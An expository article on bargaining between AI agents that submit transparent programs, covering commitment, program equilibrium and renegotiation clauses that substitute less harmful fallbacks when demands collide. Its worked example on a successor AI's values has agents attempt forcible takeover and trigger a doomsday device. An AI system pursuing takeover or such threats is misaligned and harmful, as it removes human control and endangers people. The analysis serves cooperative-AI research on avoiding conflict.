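# Renegotiation programs and conditional fallbacks for avoiding costly disagreement

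## Bargaining between agents that bind themselves in advance

Two parties can go to war even when both prefer every available agreement to war. This happens when each side irrevocably binds itself to a demand before it knows what the other has done, and the two demands turn out to be incompatible.

Economists have studied this failure since the 1950s. AI researchers have taken it up more recently because agents that can inspect one another's code can make credible commitments. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) point out that this transparency may make aggressive commitments more tempting, but also makes new kinds of cooperative commitment possible. One example is a renegotiation clause, which leaves each side's demand unchanged but substitutes an outcome less harmful than conflict if the demands are incompatible.

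### Deals, demands and commitments

One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An outcome is efficient if no available outcome is a Pareto improvement on it. In a bargaining problem, such as a buyer and a seller haggling over a house, there are several efficient outcomes and the parties disagree about which is best, so moving from one to another helps one side at the other's expense. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) contrasts this with a pure coordination problem, where the parties need to match but do not care on what. Drivers choosing a side of the road face a problem of this second kind.

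In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) observed that haggling has no natural stopping point. At any price that both buyer and seller prefer to no sale, at least one of them would have accepted a worse price, and the other knows it. Schelling argued that tactics settle the price, above all commitment, a voluntary and irreversible surrender of one's freedom to choose.

His example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would walk away. If the seller knows about the bet and prefers $16,000 to no sale, the seller accepts $16,000, and the buyer gains from having made higher prices worse for himself.

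If everyone could make such commitments at will, and everyone learned of them at once, the first to commit would win. Schelling then supposes that the parties bargain by letter, and that a letter binds its writer on signing, though the other side learns of it only when it arrives. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives. "There is then no sale; both are bound to incompatible positions." The delay alone can cause this, even if neither party is stupid or misinformed about what the house is worth.

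In a single round of bargaining, parties have an incentive to commit to aggressive demands even when they see the danger. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) studies two players who divide a unit of surplus. Each player either stays flexible or pays a small cost to commit to a share. If both stay flexible, they divide the surplus according to a known status quo. If both commit and their shares add up to more than the whole surplus, they lose it all.

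Committing to no more than one's status quo share is pointless, since staying flexible does at least as well and avoids the loss from committing. Anyone who commits will therefore ask for more. But if both players do so, their demands add up to more than the whole, even if each asks for only slightly more than the status quo share. A moderate commitment is therefore no safer than a larger one against an opponent who has also committed, and it earns less against an opponent who has not. This reasoning rules out every commitment except a demand for everything. Pei also shows that when the same players meet repeatedly and each division becomes the status quo for the next round, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every round, provided they are patient and lose little by committing. That result does not apply to high-stakes conflicts between parties who may meet only once.

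Commitments can also be conditional, binding an agent to different actions depending on what the other side does. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of countries that write climate bills whose obligations depend on the terms of other countries' bills. An unconditional commitment cannot express a promise such as "I will cut my emissions if your law says that you will cut yours."

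### Two games

Two small games serve as running examples. In the Costly War game of Macé and colleagues, the nations of Aliceland and Bobbesia must divide a contested territory worth 100 units of utility, a measure of how much a party values an outcome. Any split is possible. If they fail to agree, they fight a war that leaves each at −50. A nation that hands over the entire territory ends at 0, so even the worst deal is 50 better than war, and every split is a Pareto improvement on war. Every split is also efficient, since one nation can gain only what the other loses.

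Communication lines close before the bargaining starts, and each nation commits to a strategy without knowing the other's. Aliceland could demand the whole territory and fight if refused. If it thinks Bobbesia will give way with probability *q*, and expects war otherwise, the demand is worth 100*q* − 50(1 − *q*) = 150*q* − 50. That is better than handing over the territory if *q* is above one third, and better than a guaranteed equal split if *q* is above two thirds. If both nations are 80 percent sure that the other will give way, each expects 70 from demanding everything, but if both make the demand, they go to war and each gets −50.

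Macé and colleagues concede that demands this extreme may be unlikely. But a nation would not want to adjust its claim every time to fit the other side's, because then the other side could ask for anything. Each nation therefore has reason to be somewhat firm, but firmness on both sides produces the war.

The Scheduling Game, from DiGiovanni and colleagues, has lower stakes and is easier to write programs for. Two people ask their AI assistants to agree on a meeting time. There are three slots, and the meeting takes place only if both assistants name the same one. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

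| | Player 2 names Slot 1 | Player 2 names Slot 2 | Player 2 names Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 names Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 names Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 names Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 likes Slot 1 best and player 2 likes Slot 2 best. Slot 3 is a Pareto improvement on not meeting, but it is inefficient because moving the meeting to Slot 1 would make player 1 better off without making player 2 worse off.

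Macé and colleagues argue that players may not choose the fair outcome in either game, even though it seems obvious. Aliceland and Bobbesia could split the territory evenly, and the two assistants could toss a coin between Slots 1 and 2, but players may hold beliefs that lead them to other outcomes, as the arithmetic above shows. Macé and colleagues add that real bargaining is seldom so symmetrical.

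In an asymmetric game, players can disagree about what is fair. Stastny and colleagues use a game with two ways to cooperate, one paying (4, 1) and the other (2, 2). Someone who wants the largest total picks (4, 1), and someone who cares most about the worse-off player picks (2, 2). Someone who follows the mathematician John Nash in maximising the product of the payoffs picks a coin toss between the two, which pays (3, 1.5) on average. The product is 4.5 for the coin toss and 4 for either option alone.

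All three principles are respectable, but two companies could each train a negotiating system on a different one, without consulting each other, and find after deployment that the systems cannot agree. In experiments on such games, Stastny and colleagues found that learning algorithms designed to bring about cooperation failed to cooperate when they pursued different notions of fairness. Agents that could switch between several notions did significantly better. However, an agent that accommodates more of what others want is also easier to exploit.

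### Programs that read each other

If costly disagreement comes from committing without knowing how the other side will decide, letting each side see exactly how the other will decide might prevent it. Game theorists study this possibility through program games. A program game is built from an ordinary game, such as Costly War, called the base game. Each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other programs' source code as input and returns an action in the base game. The players submit their programs simultaneously and cannot revise them afterwards. Theorists also assume that every program eventually stops and returns an action, which rules out, for example, two programs that simulate each other forever.

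In this setting, a program is a conditional commitment that specifies a response to every program the other side might send. Its power is clearest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both defect and get 1, even though both would get 2 if they cooperated.

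Now suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The economist Preston McAfee described this program in 1984, and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, built a general theory around it. When both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium. Programs that can read each other therefore make mutual cooperation stable in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas rational players cannot achieve it in the ordinary game.

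Program games have since moved from theory to experiment. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs, and saw cooperative, deceptive and purely payoff-maximising strategies emerge.

The copy-recognising program compares text character by character, so two players who write the same idea with different variable names will defect against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players could fix this by agreeing on a standard text, because there is one obvious outcome for it to produce. A bargaining problem has no such outcome; in the Scheduling Game, player 1 would like the standard text to produce Slot 1, and player 2 would like it to produce Slot 2.

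Tennenholtz's main theorem makes the difficulty precise. It states that program equilibria can produce every outcome of the base game in which each player gets at least their threat point, which is the lowest payoff the other players can force on them. As before, the method is for everyone to submit a text that plays its part in the chosen outcome against copies of itself and punishes anyone who submits something different.

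In the Scheduling Game, the threat point is 3/7 for each player. (Player 2 can hold player 1 to 3/7 by naming Slots 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, which makes every slot player 1 could name worth 3/7 to player 1.) Meeting in Slot 1, Slot 2 or the inefficient Slot 3 gives both players more than that, so each of these outcomes is the result of some program equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, having more equilibria helped because it added a good outcome to a bad one. Bargainers, however, have at least as many equilibria to disagree about with transparency as they had without it.

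### Beliefs that may be wrong

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. The concept does not explain how players arrive at such strategies, and it cannot describe two players who each aim at a different equilibrium and end up at neither. Kalai and Lehrer (1995), in *Subjective games and equilibria*, object that it assumes players know their opponents' strategies, which they often do not.

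DiGiovanni and colleagues study what happens when players guess wrong about each other, so they use a weaker concept, subjective equilibrium. Each player *i* has a belief βᵢ, a probability distribution over the programs that the other player *j* might submit. A pair of programs and a pair of beliefs form a subjective equilibrium if each player's program is the best available given that player's own belief. That is, pᵢ maximises the expected value of Uᵢ(pᵢ, pⱼ), where Uᵢ is player *i*'s payoff and pⱼ is drawn from βᵢ. The definition does not require βᵢ to match the program that *j* actually submits. The result is a Nash equilibrium if both beliefs are correct, but otherwise almost any outcome is possible, including war.

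Kalai and Lehrer's original version of the idea, in *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, was stricter. It also required that play match what the players' beliefs led them to expect, so that experience could only confirm those beliefs. That condition makes sense for people who play the same game many times and would notice if they were wrong. DiGiovanni and colleagues drop it because two agents that submit their programs once get no chance to learn from the result.

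With suitable beliefs, most strategies appear in some subjective equilibrium, so showing that a particular strategy does proves very little. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore take on the harder task of finding programs that a player would be willing to use under every belief that meets a few stated conditions.

### A collision between transparent programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues use an example from the Scheduling Game to show how transparency can fail. Player 1 is considering the unconditional program "always Slot 1". Whether this is a good idea depends on what player 2 will submit. Player 1 thinks player 2 will probably submit a conditional program that names Slot 1 if the other program is "always Slot 1" and Slot 2 otherwise.

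Player 2 has good reason to submit the careful program. It gets player 2's favourite slot from any opponent willing to yield, and against one who will not yield, it gives way and collects 1 instead of 0. But if player 2 is likely to submit it, player 1 does best with "always Slot 1", which triggers the exception and earns 3. Player 2 can reason the same way about player 1, and submits "always Slot 2". The programs read each other but still name different slots, and both players get 0.

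Player 1 does not need to be very confident for the blunt program to make sense. If player 1 puts probability *q* on the careful program and the rest on "always Slot 2", the blunt program is worth 3*q*. A program that goes along with Slot 2 is worth 1 for certain, so the blunt program is better when *q* is above one third.

Under these beliefs, player 1 cannot do better with a program that insists on Slot 1 but makes an exception for an opponent who will not move. Player 2's careful program gives way only to the exact text "always Slot 1". Adding an exception changes the text, so the careful program stays on Slot 2 and player 1 loses the concession that made insisting worthwhile. The full results are below, again with player 1's payoff first.

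| | Player 2 is blunt ("always Slot 2") | Player 2 is careful (Slot 2, except against "always Slot 1") |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is blunt ("always Slot 1")** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1 is careful (Slot 1, except against "always Slot 2")** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Two players with careful programs also miss each other, because neither program contains the text that would make the other yield. The players meet only if one uses a blunt program and the other a careful one. Each prefers to be the one with the blunt program, so their bargaining problem over slots becomes one over programs.

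Intelligent players can hold these beliefs even if each knows that the other is in the same position and reasoning the same way. Being blunt is the best response to a careful opponent. Being careful is a best response for a player who is unsure whether the opponent is blunt or a pushover who always goes along. Being a pushover is a best response to a blunt opponent. Each of these programs is therefore a reasonable choice for a player who expects one or more of the others, so player 1 cannot rule any of them out by reasoning about what player 2 thinks, what player 2 thinks player 1 thinks, and so on.

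The ability to read each other's code does not by itself prevent costly disagreement, because the players must choose their programs before either can see the other's. This resembles Schelling's exchange of letters, except that each letter can include instructions for responding to the other. The program "Always Slot 1" contains no such instructions. If two programs of this kind conflict, the players can no longer step in, so any means of avoiding the conflict must already be in the programs.

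## How a renegotiation clause works, step by step

A renegotiation program is an ordinary bargaining program, called the default program, with an added clause. The default program sets the agent's demand. The clause names a fallback, a less harmful outcome for the two sides to play if their default demands are incompatible. The fallback takes effect only if both sides' programs have clauses that name the same fallback.

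### The algorithm

DiGiovanni and colleagues write the procedure in eight lines. In plain words, each player's program does the following:

```
Input: the counterpart's program

1  if the counterpart's program has a renegotiation clause:
2      outcome = what the two default programs do against each other
3      if both clauses name the same fallback for this outcome:
4          play this player's part of the fallback
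5      else:
6          play this player's part of the outcome
7  else:
8      run this player's default on the counterpart's program
       and play the result
```

Line 1 checks, without running the counterpart's source code, whether it consists of a default program and a list of fallbacks joined by these same eight lines. Unlike the copy-recognising program from the Prisoner's Dilemma, which accepts only an exact copy of itself, this check allows the default program and fallbacks to differ, so two players with opposite demands can both use it.

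Line 2 takes both defaults out of their frames and calculates the default outcome, which is what they would do if they played each other. Neither player has acted in the base game yet. Both programs make the same calculation from the same code, so they get the same answer.

Line 3 looks up the replacement each clause lists for that outcome. Each program can read both lists because it has the other's source code. Only the entries for this outcome matter, so two clauses can match here even if they differ on some other collision.

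If the entries agree, line 4 plays this player's part of the fallback. The counterpart's program has made the same comparison and plays the other part. If the entries differ, line 6 plays what the default would have played.

Line 8 also plays the default, but runs it on the counterpart's program exactly as submitted, whereas line 6 runs it on the counterpart's default, without the renegotiation clause.

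This matters because some defaults react to exact text. In the Scheduling Game, the careful program chooses Slot 2 unless it receives the exact text "always Slot 1", in which case it chooses Slot 1. Suppose player 1 wraps a clause around "always Slot 1", and player 2 wraps one around the careful program. If the careful program received player 1's whole submission, which is eight lines of code, it would choose Slot 2, and the players would miss a meeting that they would have had without clauses. Line 2 prevents this by running the careful program on player 1's default alone, so the program chooses Slot 1 and the players meet.

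### Which fallbacks a clause can name

The list of fallbacks has to meet two conditions, which DiGiovanni and colleagues state formally. Let *A* be the set of outcomes of the base game, where an outcome specifies an action for each player, and let uᵢ(a) be player *i*'s payoff from outcome *a*. A renegotiation function rn assigns to every outcome *a* in *A* an outcome rn(a), also in *A*, such that:

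1. uᵢ(rn(a)) ≥ uᵢ(a) for every outcome *a* and every player *i*;
2. uᵢ(rn(a)) > uᵢ(a) for at least one outcome *a* and at least one player *i*.

The first condition prevents a clause from replacing an outcome with one that is worse for anyone. The second excludes a function that changes nothing.

A clause therefore cannot change the payoffs of an efficient deal. If *a* is efficient, any change that helps one player hurts the other, so rn(a) must give both players what they already had. In the Scheduling Game, no clause can undo a meeting in Slot 1, because every other outcome gives player 1 less than 3. A clause could move a meeting from Slot 3 to Slot 1, since that raises player 1's payoff from 1 to 3 and leaves player 2's at 1.

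DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest a simple function for this game. If the two players name different slots, it sends both to Slot 3, and otherwise it leaves the outcome alone. This changes the six of the game's nine outcomes in which the players fail to meet. DiGiovanni and colleagues reason that each player might expect the other to accept the function because it treats both players alike.

The function has to cover every outcome because a player submits it before knowing which collision will occur, if any does.

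### Three runs in the Scheduling Game

Suppose player 1 submits the default "always Slot 1" with a clause that moves every failed meeting to Slot 3. The outcome then depends on player 2's program.

| Player 2's program | Lines that player 1's program follows | Slots named | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always Slot 2", with a clause naming Slot 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 and 3 | 1, 1 |
| "Always Slot 2", with a clause naming Slot 2 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 1 and 2 | 0, 0 |
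| "Always Slot 2", with no clause | 1, 8 | 1 and 2 | 0, 0 |

When both clauses name Slot 3, each program finds the other's clause and calculates that the defaults would name Slots 1 and 2. Both programs look up this collision, find Slot 3 in both lists, and name it. The players meet and get 1 each instead of nothing.

When player 2's clause names Slot 2, the programs compare fallbacks, which differ, so each player plays its default and they fail to meet. Player 1 would have received a payoff of 1 from meeting in either Slot 2 or Slot 3, so it had no reason to prefer this failure to player 2's proposal. But the algorithm has no line for accepting a different fallback that is good enough. DiGiovanni and colleagues later let each player name a set of acceptable fallbacks, which makes an overlap more likely.

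When player 2 has no clause, player 1's program goes to line 8 and runs "always Slot 1", so player 2 faces the same demand as if player 1 had no clause either.

The mismatched clause and the missing clause both leave player 1 with 0, the same as the bare defaults would. But a clause can also leave player 1 worse off than having no clause. Suppose player 2 submits the careful program without a clause. Player 1's program names Slot 1, as before. The careful program reads player 1's submission, does not find the exact text "always Slot 1", and names Slot 2. Player 1 gets 0, but would have got 3 by submitting "always Slot 1" on its own.

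The algorithm cannot prevent this, because it controls only player 1's side. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule it out by assuming that a player who considers adding a clause is certain that, whenever the two programs do not renegotiate, the counterpart's program will respond to the new program as it would have responded to the default.

### The same demands, with a cheaper collision

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, gives a higher-stakes example. Agents A and B are negotiating over which values to build into a superintelligent successor AI. If they fail to agree, each will try to take over by force. They submit their programs to a central server at the same time.

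Under its default, A demands a 50 percent share of the successor's values, whatever B does. Under its own default, B demands 80 percent and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 percent, so they are incompatible, and B sets off the device.

Now suppose both agents add a clause whose fallback is for each to attempt a takeover without using a doomsday device. A still demands 50 percent and B 80 percent. The programs calculate that these demands would lead to the device being used, find that both clauses name the same fallback, and carry it out. If A had no clause, B's program would demand 80 percent and trigger the device if A refused, as before.

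Under the fallback, the agents still fight, and one of them may end up with none of its values in the successor. They have agreed only that fighting without the device is better for both of them than fighting with it. They can agree on this even if they disagree completely about the right division.

DiGiovanni calls this property demand preservation. If d(p) is the demand that a program p makes, and f(p) is the same program with a clause added, then the arrangement is demand-preserving when d(f(pᵢ)) = d(pᵢ) for every agent *i*. Renegotiation programs satisfy this because the default sets the demand and the clause doesn't change the default. DiGiovanni says that the notion of a program's "demand" is not yet fully precise and that the terminology is provisional.

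An agent could more simply lower its demand when it foresees a conflict, but this can leave it open to exploitation. DiGiovanni considers two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before learning what the other has done. Each could commit to 60 percent unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But an opponent that can see this exception can take advantage of it by demanding more. Each system may therefore decide that an unconditional demand is safer, which again risks locking both into incompatible demands.

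In the Costly War game, suppose Aliceland demands 80 of the territory's 100 units, but its program accepts whatever is left if Bobbesia demands more than 20. Bobbesia can then demand all 100 and get them, leaving Aliceland with 0.

Suppose instead that Aliceland's program demands 80 and never accepts less, but both nations have a clause that replaces all-out war, worth −50 to each, with a limited war worth −10 to each. Bobbesia now gets −10 if it demands everything and 20 if it settles for 20, so it still does better by accepting Aliceland's terms.

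The clause weakens Bobbesia's reason to settle. Colliding with Aliceland's demand now leaves Bobbesia 30 units worse off than settling, down from 70 without the clause. A nation that expects to lose less from a collision might choose a more aggressive default. Demand preservation does not rule this out, because it only compares a program with and without its clause, with the same default in both cases.

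A clause also differs from a surrogate goal, which is a new goal that an agent gives its successor so that opponents will threaten that goal instead of what the agent really values. A clause leaves the agent's goals unchanged and offers a fallback for when bargaining fails, which the two sides play only if both have matching clauses.

### Kinds of fallback

The simplest fallback is a named compromise, such as Slot 3. Both programs can find it in the rules of the game and carry it out without further information. But the available compromise may be poor. Slot 3 gives each player 1, while a coin toss between Slots 1 and 2 gives each player 2 on average.

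To get that 2, however, both programs must use the same coin. If each tosses its own, they meet in Slot 1 a quarter of the time, meet in Slot 2 a quarter of the time, and miss each other half the time. Each player's average payoff is then (3 + 1)/4 = 1, no better than Slot 3. Macé and colleagues mention a general version of the coin toss that the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer considered. In it, the parties play as usual but choose at random among the efficient outcomes if their demands are incompatible.

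When the alternative is war, the parties can hold a lottery instead. Both Macé et al. and DiGiovanni et al. give the example of two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory. A lottery decides who gets it, and each party's chance of winning the lottery equals its chance of winning the war.

Suppose that the winner of a war takes a territory worth 100, that A would win with probability *w*, and that fighting costs each side *c*. War is worth 100*w* − *c* to A and 100(1 − *w*) − *c* to B, while the lottery is worth 100*w* to A and 100(1 − *w*) to B. Replacing war with the lottery therefore saves each side *c*, and the stronger side keeps its advantage. The −50 in the Costly War game would result, for example, if each nation had an even chance of winning and fighting cost each 100. The lottery would then give each nation 50 on average.

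The example assumes that both sides know *w* and know that they agree on it, but both sides in a war often expect to win. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 70 percent and B puts its own at 60 percent. B expects a lottery on A's terms to be worth 30 and a war to be worth 60 − *c*, so B prefers the lottery only if fighting costs more than 30. In that case, by the same arithmetic, A would also prefer B's lottery to war. But if each side's clause names only the lottery based on that side's own estimate, the fallbacks differ and the war goes ahead. Macé and colleagues note that the same thing can happen if one side insists on a lottery weighted by military strength and the other on equal odds.

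The parties bargain as they would have anyway, and if bargaining fails, they simulate the war and honour the result. They do not have to agree in advance on the probability that each side would win. They still have to agree on a simulator, and a side that expects to lose in one may hold out for another. But they may find it easier to agree on facts about troops, terrain and weapons than on a single number that decides their prospects.

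DiGiovanni cites single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a historical precedent, though one with important differences. For example, an army can still decide to attack after its champion loses, but a program that has committed to the result must abide by it.

The contest without a doomsday device saves less than a lottery or a simulation, because the agents still fight. But they have less to agree on beforehand. They only need to identify the most destructive part of the conflict and leave it out, which requires neither a shared estimate of who would win nor a simulator that both trust.

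### Recognising the other program

Line 1 depends on each program recognising a clause in the other's code. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players can read each other's source code exactly and check whether it follows a given template. They leave relaxing these assumptions to future work.

Programs that cooperate by recognising copies of themselves are fragile, because even an extra space in one program's text is enough to stop them from cooperating (Oesterheld, interviewed in the podcast episode *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan 2026). Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this could easily happen if people from different communities wrote the programs.

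The eight-line frame has the same weakness. Two developers could both want a renegotiation clause but write it slightly differently, so that each program treats the other as having no clause. Both programs would then go to line 8 and play their defaults. If the defaults don't depend on the exact wording of the other program, the developers lose only the benefit of the fallback. They could avoid that loss by publishing a standard frame in advance. Unlike a standard text that fixes the meeting slot, a standard frame favours neither side, since each developer still fills in its own demand and fallbacks.

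More fundamentally, agents may not be able to read each other's code at all. Oesterheld expects that in practice an agent usually will not see its opponent's full source code, and that developers may not want to reveal it. He suggests that an agent facing a language model might know the model's prompt but not its weights, or might have the weights but be unable to do much with them.

A renegotiation program needs especially detailed access to its counterpart because it must determine what the counterpart would have done without the clause. If the counterpart is a neural network, it may have no separate component that contains this information. DiGiovanni lists as an open question whether such arrangements can work when agents cannot precisely verify how each other's commitments would have responded in other circumstances.

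### Making sure the programs finish

Line 2 runs the two defaults against each other, so it works only if they halt. DiGiovanni and colleagues make the usual assumption that the defaults halt, which excludes defaults that simulate each other forever. Having clauses on both sides does not create a new loop, because line 1 only inspects the code and line 2 runs the defaults without their clauses.

Two programs can simulate each other and still halt. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that immediately cooperates with some small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but each also has probability ε of cooperating without starting one, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain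 cooperates, and each earlier one copies the cooperation of the program it simulated.

A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit, since the program cooperates with a constant defector only with probability ε. But a smaller ε also makes the program slower, because the average number of nested simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 when ε is 1 percent.

Because these programs respond to what an opponent does, they can cooperate with programs that are written very differently. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines how they fare against programs that prove things about their opponents. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its cooperation would lead the opponent to cooperate. It can prove this about Oesterheld's simulating program, which either cooperates outright or copies the opponent's simulated action. So both programs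 cooperate.

A renegotiation clause cannot use simulation instead of reading the counterpart's code. Running the counterpart's program shows what action it would take, but the clause also has to identify the counterpart's default and fallbacks. Simulation is more useful inside the defaults, where it lets them respond to each other without getting stuck.

Oesterheld's original method fails with three or more players because each program has to simulate at least two others. With an ε of 1 percent, each simulation starts 1.98 new ones on average, so the total keeps growing. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates the players' programs with the start of the list removed, so each simulated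 program gets a lower count than the program that called it. The count eventually reaches zero, and Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs halt with probability 1.

Even so, the average running time is infinite when ε is small, because the number of simulations multiplies at every level. Most of these simulations are duplicates, so if the programs store and reuse each result, the average running time becomes finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε, provided that each program's rule for choosing an action is quick to run.

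The renegotiation clause also needs shared random numbers if defaults randomise, because both programs must get the same result at line 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues restrict their algorithm to programs that do not randomise, and say that extending it is straightforward. Suppose player 1's default tosses a coin between Slots 1 and 2, player 2's default is "always Slot 2", and both clauses send failed meetings to Slot 3. If the two programs use the same toss, the players meet in Slot 2 half the time and in Slot 3 the other half, which gives them 1 and 2 on average.

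If each program makes its own toss at line 2, the results differ half the time. When they differ, one program calculates that the defaults would meet and names Slot 2, while the other calculates that they would collide and names Slot 3. Overall, the players meet in Slot 2 a quarter of the time and in Slot 3 another quarter, for average payoffs of 0.5 and 1. Without any clauses, the defaults would have met in Slot 2 half the time, for average payoffs of 0.5 and 1.5. The clauses therefore leave Player 2 worse off, even though both players proposed the same fallback.

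## When the clause leaves no one worse off

If two programs do not randomise, or if they share the same random draws, adding the same clause to both cannot leave either player worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues give a short proof for programs that do not randomise. The result is narrower than it may seem, and real parties would have to meet several conditions that hold automatically in a program game.

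### The definition and the proof

Let *p* = (p₁, p₂) be a pair of programs, and let Uᵢ(p) be player *i*'s payoff when the programs play each other. A transformation *f* replaces each program with a new one, so f(p) = (f₁(p₁), f₂(p₂)). Player *i* can apply fᵢ without knowing which program the other player will submit.

DiGiovanni and colleagues call *f* a safe Pareto improvement, or SPI, if:

1. Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every pair of programs *p* and every player *i*;
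2. Uᵢ(f(p)) > Uᵢ(p) for at least one pair *p* and at least one player *i*.

These conditions resemble the ones for a renegotiation function, but they compare pairs of programs instead of outcomes. A proposition establishes that, for any renegotiation function rn, if *f* wraps each player's program in the eight-line frame with rn as the list of fallbacks, then *f* is an SPI.

Let *a* be the outcome that p₁ and p₂ would produce without clauses. With the frame, both clauses use the same rn, so they give the same fallback for *a*, and the programs play rn(a). By the definition of a renegotiation function, player *i*'s payoff uᵢ(rn(a)) is at least uᵢ(a), the payoff without the clauses, so condition 1 holds.

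Condition 2 requires that rn raise some player's payoff relative to at least one outcome, and that some pair of programs produce that outcome. Two constant programs, which play the same action against everyone, can produce it if the rules allow such programs, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explicitly assumes that they do. In the Scheduling Game, "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2" are such a pair.

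### What "every pair" covers

The proof depends only on the outcome that p₁ and p₂ produce, so it holds whether the programs demand a lot, demand little or are badly written. The players do not have to estimate how likely a collision is.

Most compromises leave at least one side worse off. In the Costly War game, an Aliceland that is 80 percent sure of getting its way will turn down an even split. But a clause that replaces all-out war with a limited war worth −10 does not leave it worse off by its own estimate. If Bobbesia gives way, Aliceland still gets 100, and if not, it gets −10 instead of −50. Its expected payoff rises from 70 to 78.

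However, condition 1 has the same *p* on both sides. Like demand preservation, it does not imply that the players will choose the same programs once they know about the clause.

Suppose that without clauses each nation would have demanded half the territory and received 50. With the clause, each knows that a collision leads only to a limited war, so each demands 80 and both end up with −10. The proposition holds for both pairs of demands, because the clause doesn't change the payoffs from an even split and raises the payoffs from a collision. Yet each nation is 60 worse off than it would have been without clauses.

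### Delegates whose play nobody can predict

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea in a different setting. In its example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament appoints a delegate, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. The parliaments trust their delegates' judgement but cannot predict it, and Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the parliaments cannot or will not assign probabilities to what the delegates will do.

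A country without an army gets −5 against a country with one, so each delegate does better by arming, whatever the other does. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war and each country gets −3.

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that each parliament forbid its delegate to raise an army if the other parliament does the same. Each would also tell its delegate to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

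| Delegates' choices | Countries' payoffs with armies | Payoffs in the new instructions | Countries' real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices, but a clash of demands is now harmless. This argument assumes that delegates never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

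Suppose each delegate demands the desert with probability 1/4, which is the game's only symmetric equilibrium. War then breaks out one time in sixteen, and each country gets 0.75 on average. The new instructions raise that average to 1. The parliaments do not need to believe this calculation to adopt the instructions, because no combination of choices leaves either country worse off.

Line 2 of a renegotiation program calculates what the defaults would have done, so the program does not rely on the assumption that similar games lead to similar play. However, it requires access to the other side's code.

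The two approaches also differ in the baseline they improve on. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the new instructions with telling the delegates to play the real game as well as they can. This comparison does not rule out that a parliament would prefer some third instruction to both. DiGiovanni describes this as a gap in the justification for SPIs, and Oesterheld has pointed it out too. The definition for program games aims to close the gap by covering any original programs the players might use, not only one default.

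Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider delegates who can coordinate more closely. Each delegate first chooses a label for "demand" or "refrain", which has no effect on its own. The delegates then see each other's labels and carry out whatever the parliaments have assigned to that combination. The parliaments can leave the efficient outcomes unchanged and replace a clash of demands with a random draw among efficient outcomes. For example, a fair coin could decide which country gets the desert, giving each country a payoff of 1 on average.

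This is the closest forerunner of the renegotiation clause. It requires an extra round of communication, and coordinating must not itself change the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that it could change them in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Drivers earn admiration by accepting a grave risk, so they may earn none if a coin toss decides who swerves.

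### Acting on a revealed default

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for SPIs that don't require seeing inside anyone's decision-making. They consider only promises that others can verify afterwards from what happened, because someone who breaks a promise can be punished in court or lose reputation only if others can tell it was broken.

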